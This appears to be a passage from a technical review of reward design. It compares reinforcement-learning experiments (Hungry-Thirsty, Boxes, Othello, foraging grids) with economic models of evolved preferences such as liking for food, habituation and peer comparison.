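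Sorg tested both methods in a marble maze, a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent scored 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a pit sent it back to the start. In the test of sparse sampling, one move in five slipped sideways, and the planner sampled two outcomes for each action. The general reward had a separate value for every combination of state, action and next state, while the shaping reward had one potential for each state. Sorg adjusted both rewards during the agent's life according to its score.

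Over 100 trials, the general reward outperformed shaping at every planning depth, and agents that used it came close to the best possible behaviour whether they planned one step ahead or several. With the exact long-run values as leaf scores, planning three steps ahead was worse than planning one, because the deeper tree gave sampling errors more chances to affect the result. Results were similar for UCT with 100 simulations per decision in a maze without accidental moves. Leaf scores helped UCT less at depth 15 than at depth 5, while the general reward led to near-optimal behaviour at both.

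The general reward had many more adjustable values than the shaping reward, which may have contributed to its lead in the maze. Sorg removed this difference in tests on Othello, a board game in which two players place pieces on 64 squares and try to finish with the most pieces. Both rewards used the same 64 weights, one per square, to score the board. After every move, the general reward gave the agent the weighted total, while shaping gave it only the change in that total. An agent that took a valuable corner and kept it for ten moves would receive the corner's weight ten times with the general reward but only once with shaping.

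The learning player faced a fixed opponent that used the same planner but received reward only for the result: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. When both players looked two moves ahead, the general reward had no advantage. At 16 moves, it beat all the shaping rewards. At 32 moves, the best general reward and the best shaping reward did not differ significantly, perhaps because 100 simulations were too few for such long sequences. The player with the general reward scored about 0.94 per game when it looked 16 moves ahead and its opponent looked two. A player that looked two moves ahead and used leaf scores learned from self-play scored 0.88. The deeper planning may account for part of this gap.

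These tests show that another reward can outperform the best shaping reward, but only for some planners at some depths. In the maze, the better reward also served the original goal, because it brought the agent closer to the highest-scoring behaviour. A reward that isn't potential-based can therefore still serve the designer's goal.

### When a head start is enough

Shaping can explain a gain that comes from finding good behaviour sooner or from making up for a planning horizon that is too short. It can also explain some gains in short lives, where an early advantage has little time to fade. It cannot explain a lasting gain in an agent that still behaves badly after learning all it can from the original reward. It also cannot explain a gain that depends on distinguishing routes with the same start, end and original reward.

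The two explanations also predict different behaviour in animals. If curiosity were only a head start, it should weaken once an animal had learned that exploring a place brought no food or other primary reward. In the experiments Barto reviewed, the chance to explore kept its appeal without such rewards. Singh and colleagues also point out that psychologists consider intrinsic rewards as long-lasting as food rewards. Persistent curiosity therefore fits a lasting primary reward better than a head start, although a head start that fades slowly could look the same in a short experiment.

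## Economic models of evolved preferences

In economics, a utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options to rank them. Economists usually take this function as given, but some theorists have asked which one natural selection would favour, and why people care about food and sex as well as the number of their descendants. Utility plays the role of reward in this work, but most of the agents do not learn. They compare their options using their existing beliefs, so if a reward other than fitness helps them, it must do so without speeding up learning.

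Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson describe a simple case in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a talk at Simon Fraser University. As in Barto's example of the foraging animal, selection makes food rewarding and the individual learns where to find it, which together can produce the best possible choice. This does not explain why an agent that cared only about offspring could not work out for itself that it has to eat.

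### A liking that corrects a mistaken belief

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that mutation and selection can adjust a liking much more easily than they can build in knowledge. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others, selection favours those who eat the right amount, however complicated the effect of carrots on health. To reach the same diet by reasoning, an individual would need inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects, because trial and error would take too long to show how a particular nutrient affects births.

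In their model, an agent has one chance to eat some food. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it refuses, with probability q. Both probabilities can vary from one occasion to the next. The agent receives a signal about each and turns the signals into estimates p̂ and q̂, using the same rule for both. It gets a reward of 1 for success and an extra reward y for the act of eating, so it eats when

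p̂ + y > q̂

An agent with y = 0 has a fitness-based reward. To find the best y, consider the occasions on which the agent is indifferent, which are those where p̂ − q̂ = −y. A slight increase in y makes it eat on these occasions and changes none of its other decisions. The increase therefore raises fitness if eating is, on average, the better choice on these occasions, and lowers it otherwise. At the best y, the two options are equally good on average whenever the agent is indifferent:

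𝔼[ p − q | p̂ − q̂ = −y ] = 0

If the agent interprets its signals correctly, y = 0 satisfies this condition, and a liking for food can only do harm. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that eating is, on average, no worse when the agent judges it more favourably. Fitness then has a single peak, which selection can reach through small changes in y.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the signal about q is worthless and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When it is indifferent, p equals q̂ − y, so p lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − y and averages (1 − y)/2. Setting this average equal to 1/3 gives y = 1/3. The chances of success follow from the same assumptions:

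| Agent | Eats when | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | p > q̂ | 50.0% |
| Reward for success, plus 1/3 for eating | p + 1/3 > q̂ | 52.5% |
| Knows that q = 1/3, reward for success only | p > 1/3 | 55.6% |
| Knows that q = 1/3, plus 1/3 for eating | Always | 50.0% |

The liking for food makes up for less than half of what the agent loses by not knowing the true value of q. It stops the agent from turning down some good food, but it also makes the agent accept some bad food. If the agent could learn q, the same liking would cancel the whole benefit of knowing it, as the last row shows.

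The result therefore depends on the agent's misunderstanding being permanent. A different rule for turning signals into estimates would not help an agent with y = 0, because as long as higher signals give higher estimates, it eats exactly when the signal about eating is higher than the other signal. To do better, it would need separate rules for evidence of different quality, but Samuelson and Swinkels assume it has only one. They admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but argue that no brain could have the right rule for every situation it meets. This weaker claim is plausible and is enough to support their conclusion that some liking or aversion will usually help.

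In this model, the best reward for an action depends only on the agent's error about the action's value when the choice is close. For example, an agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not also need to like courtship. Rayo and Robson, in the paper with the same title as their talk, also conclude that the strength of an evolved preference need not be proportional to its contribution to fitness.

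The best reward can depend on things that don't affect fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak the agent would have to hunt for with one already in front of it. In one version, eating leads to success with an average probability of 9/16 in both situations, and refusing with a probability of 1/2. The probability of success from eating varies more when the agent has to hunt, so the agent is more likely to be right when it thinks a hunt is a bad idea. The best extra reward for eating is 1/8 when the agent has to hunt and 3/8 when the steak is at hand. If the agent must like steak equally in both situations, a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten makes up the difference. Such an agent feels temptation and may be better off keeping steak out of sight.

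### Where experience comes too late

Samuelson and Swinkels also apply their reasoning to dangers that an agent might learn about. Suppose that one crossing in a thousand of a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite, and the other crossings give no sign of snakes. A poisonous mushroom kills twice in a thousand meals and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it survive and discover their mistake. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it until a snake bites. An inborn fear is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms, and it works best if it persists even when the individual comes to believe there is no danger.

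In Samuelson and Swinkels's account of Robson's 2001 argument, agents have to learn from experience which foods are useful where they live. If they attached utility only to descendants, their sample would be too small to learn from. Suppose one diet gives a 60% chance of a birth each year and another gives 50%. After ten years on each, the worse diet will have led to at least as many births as the better one in about two cases out of five. A reward for certain nutrients gives the agent information at every meal. Late and rare feedback is a problem even for an agent that reasons perfectly from the births it has seen, if it starts without knowing that nutrients matter.

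### Rewards on a limited scale

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, consider a different limitation. Their agent understands the consequences of its actions but cannot detect small differences in reward. They call the reward happiness, and conclude that it should measure success relative to a benchmark that changes over time.

In the 2005 draft of the paper, the agent chooses between ways of gathering fruit. It knows how much each way brings on average and how much luck affects the harvest. Its reward lies between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1, and it cannot rank two actions whose expected rewards differ by no more than a small amount. If the agent could detect any difference, every reward that increased with the harvest would lead to the best action, and if the scale had no limits, a steep enough reward would make even tiny differences easy to detect.

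Suppose one method brings in 10 fruits on average and another brings in 9, both harvests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent notices only differences in expected reward above 0.05. If its reward rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for a hundred, the expected rewards differ by 0.01, and the agent cannot tell the methods apart. If the reward instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 fruits, the better method earns the reward about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, a difference of 0.2. No other reward function between 0 and 1 gives a larger difference, because this one gives full reward for every harvest that is more likely with the better method and none for the rest.

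Rayo and Becker prove that the best reward in their model always jumps from low to high at a threshold. As the smallest difference the agent can detect shrinks towards zero, the best threshold approaches the average harvest of the best available action. The threshold therefore has to move when conditions change. In a rich season, when the two methods bring 20 and 19 fruits on average, both harvests almost always exceed the old threshold of 9.5, so an agent that kept it would again be unable to choose between them.

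The best threshold is the best prediction of what the agent could achieve. If good and bad conditions persist, this prediction depends on the agent's own last harvest, which produces habituation. If everyone shares the same weather, it depends on what others have gathered, which produces comparison with peers. In a case that combines lasting individual differences with shared shocks,

threshold = own last harvest + (peers' average now − peers' average last time)

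Suppose someone's harvest falls from 10 to 8 while their peers' average falls from 12 to 9. Their threshold is 10 + 9 − 12 = 7, so they are satisfied with 8, even though it is less than they had before and less than their peers' average.

The sudden jump depends on further assumptions. Rayo and Becker obtain a smooth S-shaped curve if extreme levels of happiness are costly to the body. They also note that the slope should spread out if the agent knows things about its prospects that the threshold does not reflect. Using a more general model, Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, finds that utility should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes severely reduce fitness. A forager who rarely comes close to starving might still need reward to rise steeply at small harvests, because a mistake there can be fatal.

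Habituation also creates a problem for agents that think ahead. A large harvest today raises tomorrow's threshold, so an agent that wants to be happy later may gain by gathering less now. Rayo and Becker avoid this mainly by assuming the agent cares only about its current reward. They add that holding back would bring no benefit if the threshold depended on what the agent could have gathered rather than what it did gather. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, find that anticipating such adjustments can distort choices between the present and the future. The distortion is smaller if the utility that guides a choice differs from the utility the agent later experiences. The problem also matters for reinforcement learning, because a Q-learning agent's values include the rewards it expects later.

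### A search over habituation and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), tested relative rewards in agents that learn. They used Q-learning agents in small grid worlds with walls, food and poison. An agent scored 1 for each step at the food and −1 for each step at the poison. Its reward had three parts:

reward = w₁ r + w₂ [ r − Q(s, a) ] + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the score for the step, and Q(s, a) is the agent's current value for the action it took. The w₂ part therefore compares the score with the agent's expectation, which changes as it learns. The w₃ part compares the score with a fixed aspiration level ρ. Each weight could take eleven values from 0 to 1, which gave 1,330 combinations once Dubey and colleagues had left out the one with three zeros. They also searched over aspiration levels, and tuned the step size and the rate of random actions. They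 judged each reward by the agent's average total score over 100 environments:

| World (7 × 7 squares) | Score only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food, 2,500 steps | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal, 12,500 steps | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps, 5,000 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

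Comparing rewards with an aspiration level makes the agent explore, as a small constant penalty does. An empty square's reward falls short of the aspiration level, so each visit to one makes unvisited squares look better. If the aspiration level were below zero, the reward from an empty square would exceed it, and the agent might keep returning to empty squares and never find the food.

On a larger grid of 13 × 13 squares, where food was harder to reach, comparison alone did less well, with an average score of 103, against 130 with expectation added and 134 with all three parts. Each meal sent the agent to another square, often one whose value had become very low after many disappointing visits. Some agents began to take detours on the way to the food, or to visit the empty squares beside it more often than the food itself.

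The gains over the score-only reward are large, but they do not show that the agents needed a goal other than fitness. A fixed aspiration level only subtracts a constant from every reward, and Singh and colleagues allow for such constants when they look for the best fitness-based reward. By Wiewiora's result, subtracting w₃ρ at each step has the same effect as raising every starting value by w₃ρ/(1 − γ). The best comparison agent in the first world had w₃ = 0.4, ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so its reward had the same effect as starting values of 36 on a scale where the highest possible value is 40. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting values, but an agent with a fixed aspiration level learns identically to a score-only agent whose starting values are higher by this amount.

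Collecting the terms that contain Q(s, a) shows that the expectation part makes the agent's learning rule equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂) and a step size of α(1 + w₂). With w₂ = 0.1, the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The agent becomes more short-sighted, so it gives the food's location a lower value and abandons it sooner when the food moves. All 1,330 rewards are therefore equivalent to fitness-based rewards for a learner with other settings. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.99 and the starting values at zero, so their results show that relative rewards help this particular learner, but a score-only agent with better settings might have done equally well.

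This equivalence does not cover aspirations that change during life. Dubey and colleagues tested them in a simpler task with ten options that paid random amounts. Over 5,000 choices, the score-only agent earned 4,384, an agent with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,649, and one whose aspirations rose early in life earned 4,796. A standard exploration method that favours rarely tried options earned more than all three, with 4,876. When all ten options were almost equally good, comparison brought no gain but still lowered the agents' rewards.

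### Choosing once and learning over time

The economic models support the claim that a reward other than fitness can help an agent with limitations. Samuelson and Swinkels also prove, within their model, that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world does best when rewarded only for fitness, as Sorg and colleagues conjectured for unbounded agents. Dubey and colleagues chose Q-learning partly for its severe limitations, and their agents explored by taking random actions, so their suggestion that learning could favour relative rewards "regardless of the agent's constraints" is too strong.

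The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model makes only one decision and so cannot use what it finds out, which means the model can explain a taste for food but not curiosity. In reinforcement learning, a reward also affects which experiences the agent has, and these can correct or entrench its mistakes. A liking that compensates for a fixed error may therefore be too strong for an agent that gradually learns the truth.

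Like the definition of the optimal reward function, the model of Samuelson and Swinkels leaves out competition between individuals with the same preferences. The economists built these models to explain temptation, habituation and peer comparison, which psychologists had already described, so the models' success in producing them is weak evidence that they evolved for the proposed reasons. Stronger evidence would have to show that people's brains and choices have the limits the models assume. Robson and Robalino (2025) address part of this in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, which reviews how the human brain implements utility and what such models predict about modern behaviour.

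## Exhaustive search over rewards in small simulated worlds

In 2009, Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward function in two small worlds, Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes. Unlike the agents in most of the economic models, theirs had to learn, and each had only one lifetime to do it.

Both worlds are 6 × 6 grids, divided into four 3 × 3 rooms by barriers with gaps in them. The agent can move north, south, east or west, but a move sometimes fails, and a move into a wall always does. Food and other useful things are in the corners, and their positions vary between lives but not within one. The agent uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and takes a random action with probability ε. Its Q-table starts with random values between −0.001 and 0.001.

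### Three classes of reward

To score a reward function, Singh and colleagues simulated many lives, each in a randomly chosen world, and averaged the fitness. They repeated this for a range of step sizes α and exploration rates ε, and kept the highest average. This compared each reward function at its best settings. With one shared setting, a reward function could have scored highest just because it happened to suit that setting.

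The experiments compared three classes of reward. A simple fitness-based reward gives a positive number for events that raise fitness and 0 for everything else. A fitness-based reward can use any two numbers for these two cases. An unrestricted reward can also distinguish between situations that are equal in fitness, such as being thirsty and not being thirsty.

The gap between the best simple fitness-based reward and the best fitness-based reward shows how much the agent gains from a constant reward or penalty at every step. The gap between the best fitness-based reward and the best unrestricted one shows how much it gains from being rewarded for something other than fitness.

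### How a small penalty drives exploration

A constant penalty matters because of the way an agent's table changes when nothing happens. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that, in some square, the highest entry in the table is 0.0008, for a move that runs into a wall. The next highest is 0.0004. If the reward is 0, the agent stays where it is and the entry for the move becomes

0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.0008) = 0.0007992

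The entry has fallen by 0.1 per cent. Apart from its occasional random actions, the agent will walk into the wall about 690 times before it prefers another move. If the reward is −0.01 instead, the first attempt lowers the entry to −0.0002, and the agent immediately tries another move.

The penalty also draws the agent towards unexplored places. While the agent finds no food, the entries for actions it has tried sink towards −1, the long-run value of losing 0.01 at every step. The entries for untried actions stay near 0, so those actions look better. Q-learning passes values from each square to its neighbours, so a square at the edge of unexplored ground also looks better than one surrounded by familiar squares. Starting values like these, which are higher than the true ones, are called optimistic.

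A simple fitness-based reward cannot produce this effect, because an agent whose value estimates are zero does not lower them when it finds an empty square. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the best simple fitness-based reward did very poorly in Hungry-Thirsty. It also did far worse than the best unrestricted reward in Boxes. Wiewiora's result implies that higher starting values would have helped an agent with a simple fitness-based reward as much as the penalty does.

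### Hungry-Thirsty

In Hungry-Thirsty, one corner has food and another has water, and neither ever runs out. After eating, the agent is not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but eating fails when the agent is thirsty. The agent cannot stay at the food, because after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. If the food is five steps from the water, the agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching it before getting thirsty. If the food is ten steps away, the chance is 35%.

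The agent knows its location and whether it is hungry or thirsty. The rewards in the search could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them in lives of 75,000 steps. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of the rewards outperformed the best fitness-based reward throughout life. To see what they had in common, Singh and colleagues calculated a thirst penalty for each: the reward for being hungry but not thirsty minus the reward for being both. They left out the two values for not being hungry because the agent is so rarely in that state. For the same reason, the surprisingly high reward of 1.0 for being thirsty just after a meal probably means little.

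Every reward that did better than the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty. A penalty of 0.04 (the difference between −0.01 and −0.05) gave the highest fitness, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties gave any advantage.

We can see why a penalty of this size helps by working out what a drink is worth. With a fitness-based reward, drinking brings no reward of its own. The agent learns its value only after it has found food and the value of eating has spread back along the route to the water. With the thirst penalty, each step without thirst costs 0.04 less, starting with the first drink. The chance of still not being thirsty falls by a factor of 0.9 at each step, so a drink is worth

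0.04 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.37

The agent can therefore learn to go to the water before it has ever found the food. Once it reaches the food without being thirsty, it can eat at every step until its thirst returns. Each of those steps gives about 0.51 more reward than being hungry, so by the same calculation the spell of eating is worth about 4.7, far more than drinking.

Some rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time but still led to low fitness, because the agent spent too much time drinking. For example, suppose the reward for being hungry but not thirsty were 0.5 instead of −0.01. The agent could then drink continually and get about as much reward at every step as it gets for eating. Going to the food would add almost nothing, and the agent would get −0.05 per step as it walked back thirsty. It would therefore get the most reward by staying at the water and starving.

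Agents with the best reward learned to travel back and forth between the water and the food. They seldom left that route, so their policies in the other rooms stayed mostly random. The reward reflects that water is useful in every life, while each agent has to learn where the water is. Singh and colleagues regard the result as a simple example of how an ordinary bodily reward, the relief of thirst, can arise when fitness counts only food.

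### Boxes

In Boxes, two of the four corners contain a box, which makes six possible worlds. A closed box contains prey for the agent to eat. When the agent opens the box, it stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat in that step before the prey escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and it then contains prey again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The agent can see the state of both boxes from anywhere.

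The search covered 54,000 rewards that depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues give averages over 200 sampled worlds for two versions of the experiment. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. These rewards came out best:

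| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
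| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both the best fitness-based rewards include a small penalty for being hungry, which makes the starting values optimistic. The best unrestricted rewards also favour opening a box. In the constant condition, an agent that opens a box gets 0.1 or 0.2 even if it fails to eat. In the step condition, opening a box only reduces the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 for one step.

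Both unrestricted rewards also give more for a meal when the other box is open. In the constant condition, an agent that stays at one box gets 0.3 for each meal because the other box stays closed. It can get 0.7 if it has recently opened the other box as well.

### Opening boxes before there is food

The step condition is the clearest case of a reward for something with no immediate use. For the first half of life, nothing the agent does can raise its fitness. With the best reward, it still learns where the boxes are and how to reach and open them, because opening a box reduces its penalty for one time step. Singh and colleagues compare this period to childhood play.

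When food appears, the agent only has to learn to eat it. It should learn this quickly because it can sense whether there is food in its square, so a box with food is a situation it has never met. Its table entries for that situation are still near 0, while those for familiar situations have fallen well below 0 after thousands of steps with penalties. Untried actions there, including eating, therefore look attractive. In the simulations, agents with the best reward ate at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards.

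Agents with the best fitness-based reward were slow to eat at first and improved over the second half of life. During the first half, they got a reward of −0.01 at every step whatever they did, so they could not learn to prefer opening boxes to other actions. The effect of optimistic starting values also had 10,000 steps to fade before exploration could lead to food.

This result depends on the fact that every world in the search provided food, and only in boxes. If food had appeared somewhere else in half of the lives, a reward for opening boxes would have helped less, and perhaps not at all.

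### Waiting at one box or moving between two

With the best reward, agents ran back and forth and ate from both boxes. With the best fitness-based reward, they mostly stayed near one box, chosen more or less by accident, and waited for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time than agents with the best reward, but didn't spend enough time eating.

Singh and colleagues say that using both boxes leads to higher fitness in most of the worlds. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average trip between boxes. They chose the closing probability by experiment to make moving between boxes worthwhile.

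Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion. They calculated the chance that the nearer box would close before the agent could reach the other one, averaged it over the six worlds, and got 0.684. Because this is more than half, they concluded that the best policy was to wait at one box. Their formula and distances actually give 0.57. More importantly, the chance of one event coming before another does not determine which policy brings more meals, and an agent that learns can follow different policies in different worlds.

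We can compare the two policies directly by assuming that moves never fail. An agent that stays at one box waits ten steps on average for the box to close, then takes one step to open it and one to eat. An agent that alternates between boxes walks to the other box, waits there if it is still open, and then takes the same two steps.

| Steps between the boxes | Number of worlds | Average steps per meal, waiting | Average steps per meal, alternating |
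|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 12.0 | 17.3 |

Alternating is better in three of the six worlds, and waiting is better in the other three. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that always alternated would eat 862 meals on average across the worlds, and one that always waited would eat 833.

An agent that watches both boxes can do better than this. Suppose the boxes are ten steps apart and the far one is closed. If the agent sets off towards it but turns back whenever the near box closes within the first four steps, its next meal comes after about 10 steps instead of 12. Using the second box therefore helps in five of the six worlds, which supports Singh and colleagues. But the advantage is modest, and failed moves would reduce it by making trips longer. Agents that stayed at one box lost little by doing so, so most of the gap between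 them and agents with the best reward may have come from slower learning.

### Testing the winners again

The highest score among thousands of rewards is probably due partly to luck. If all 54,000 rewards in Boxes had been equally good, the top scorer would still have tended to land about four standard errors above the average (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one reward's score). Singh and colleagues report highly significant differences between classes (p < 10⁻⁵) in tests comparing agents in matched simulations. They do not mention correcting for having picked the top scorer, or scoring it again on new lives before comparing it.

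Luck is a poor explanation for the results in Hungry-Thirsty, because every reward that did better than the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Luck would also have produced some high scores among rewards that favoured being thirsty. The winning rewards are also unlikely to have been fitted to an unusual sample of worlds, since Boxes has only six possible worlds and Hungry-Thirsty has twelve, so a large sample contains each of them many times. Because the search already covered all these worlds, the experiments provide little evidence of how well such rewards would work in other kinds of world.

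Dabney and Barto came close to an independent test by giving the winning rewards to new agents in newly sampled worlds and comparing them with fitness-based rewards they had written by hand. They used the same sample of worlds for every reward, because some worlds are much harder than others. They also used a different learner, a form of Sarsa that chose among all actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely.

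In Boxes, agents with the winning reward collected a total fitness of 13,374 over 30 lives, compared with 11,847 for agents with the fitness-based reward. This works out to about 446 versus 395 meals per life, a gain of 13%. In Hungry-Thirsty, the winning reward performed about as well as a fitness-based reward that gave 1 for becoming not hungry and −0.1 for everything else.

The gain in Boxes therefore also appeared with a different learner, although 30 lives is a small sample and Dabney and Barto give no significance test. The weaker result in Hungry-Thirsty does not show that the original gain was due to chance, because the learner was different.

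### Hand-picked features

The searches were exhaustive only in the sense that Singh and colleagues tried every reward on their list. A reward in Boxes has seven values, and they tried 54,000 combinations, which corresponds to fewer than five options for each value. They chose those options after trying various rewards in the same worlds. They also let rewards depend on the state of the boxes specifically so that a reward could encourage playing with them. The search showed that such a reward was useful and how large it should be, but the researchers had already picked out the boxes as relevant.

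*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) relaxed both restrictions in Hungry-Thirsty. It used genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs and keeps those that score best. Each program calculated a reward from its inputs. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best program outperformed the winner of the exhaustive search because it could use values that were not on the original list. When programs also received the agent's position, the best one did slightly better still. Position may have helped because food and water are always in corners, although their locations change from life to life.

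Niekum also gave some programs two or four extra inputs that were random numbers, which slowed the search only a little. In this small world, then, the features did not have to be hand-picked, because the search could find the relevant ones among a few irrelevant ones. An animal's nervous system contains vastly more events that evolution could make rewarding, and an experiment with eight inputs cannot show how well selection would work with so many.

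The list also left out all potential-based rewards except constants, because its rewards depended only on the agent's current state. The search could therefore find a lasting penalty for thirst but could not test a bonus for drinking that the agent lost when it became thirsty again.

Such a bonus might have worked well. Dabney and Barto tested a shaping reward in a simpler grid with three rooms and a goal that never moved. To set the potentials, they first estimated the value of each state with 200,000 steps of Q-learning. The best reward they could find by other means only matched this shaping reward. When they instead used the estimated values themselves as rewards, the agent found a loop of high-reward states and stayed there, away from the goal.

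### Better exploration instead of a better reward

The world doesn't change during an agent's life in Hungry-Thirsty or in the constant condition of Boxes, so the winning rewards help there by making agents learn faster. An agent that learns better might gain the same advantage without a new reward.

Such a learner could do well in Hungry-Thirsty. The agent's table has at most 36 × 4 × 6 = 864 entries (36 squares, four combinations of hunger and thirst, and six actions), and a life of 75,000 steps is long enough to try each one more than 80 times. An agent that recorded what each action did and used that record to plan would need only a few trials of each action to work out a good route between water and food. It could then follow that route for most of its life, so a thirst penalty would improve little. Singh and colleagues adjusted how often their agent acted at random but did not try a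 more systematic way of exploring.

More experience may have a similar effect. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues later ran Q-learning for 400,000 steps in a version of Hungry-Thirsty that restarted every 200 steps. The best of their 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was fitness-based, giving −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for not being hungry.

The advantage of a reward for opening boxes is harder to explain away in the step condition of Boxes. An agent that explored efficiently at the start of life would learn nothing useful about food and would have no reason to look again later. It would need a rule that made it return regularly to things it had already tried. This rule would help it notice when food appeared but would also send it back to empty squares, whereas a reward for opening boxes directs it to the two boxes. Neither study of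 Boxes included an agent with such a rule, so how much of the advantage would remain is unknown.

In both worlds, the agent can see everything it needs to choose well, so its mistakes come from too little experience. More experience would not help in the hidden-food test, because there the agent cannot see everything it needs.

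## Experiments that vary what the agent cannot do

In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, the reward varied while the agent's abilities stayed the same, so the results cannot show which of its limits made a new reward useful. Sorg and colleagues tested this more directly in five experiments. In each, they gave an agent a known limitation, searched for the reward that helped it most, and compared how well it did with that reward and with a fitness-based one. In two, they also varied how severe the limitation was.

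Four of the experiments take place in small foraging worlds, where the score is the average number of meals per step over 200,000 steps. Over such long runs, faster learning can raise the score only slightly. Sorg and colleagues chose each reward by its score in runs of 10,000 steps, then scored it again in 200 longer runs to guard against choosing a reward that had done well by luck.

### How far the agent plans ahead

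The first world is a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors connected only at the left edge. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The agent can always see the worm. Like the agent in the six-cell corridor, it plans d steps ahead, but it has to learn its model by counting the results of its actions.

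The farthest worm is six moves away. Eating takes another step, and the reward counts one step later, so an agent that looks eight steps ahead can always plan its way to food. With a smaller d and a fitness-based reward, the agent chooses at random among its five actions (four moves and eating) until the worm comes within range. Assuming an accurate model, we can calculate how long each meal takes:

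| Steps the agent looks ahead (d) | Average steps per meal, fitness-based reward |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 165 |
| 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 82 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 6 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 7.7 |
| 8 or 9 | 6.3 |

The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently. If the agent last took an action in its current situation c steps ago, taking it again earns 1 − 1/c. An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. For each d from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on the two parts.

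As in the six-cell corridor, the new reward brought large gains at intermediate depths but none at d = 0 or at d = 8 and above. At some depths, the agent with the new reward did at least as well as an agent that used the fitness-based reward and looked two steps further ahead. Two extra steps of lookahead can help a lot in this grid. Looking six steps ahead instead of four, for example, cuts the time per meal from 48 steps to about 13.

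The gain comes when the worm is out of range. An agent that moves at random keeps walking into walls and retracing its steps, whereas one rewarded for neglected actions goes somewhere it has not been lately. Planning eight steps ahead would remove the problem, which is easy in a world of nine squares. The case for changing the reward is stronger in larger worlds, where planning far enough ahead may take too much computing time.

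### Food the agent cannot see

The second experiment uses the same grid, but the agent can detect the worm only when they are in the same square. The agent can now plan any number of steps ahead, but its model treats the current observation as a complete description of the world, so it does not account for which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

| Agent | Meals per step | Steps per meal |
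|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | about 165 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the agent eats about 700 times less often than one that acts at random. To see why, suppose it wanders about and finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now contains one case in which entering that square led to a worm, and no such case for the other two corridors. The next worm must be in one of those two, but the agent returns to the top corridor, finds nothing, steps out and tries again. Each failure lowers the model's estimate of the chance of a worm there, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3, then 1 in 4 and so on, but never to zero. The estimate for the other corridors is exactly zero, so the agent keeps returning to the top one.

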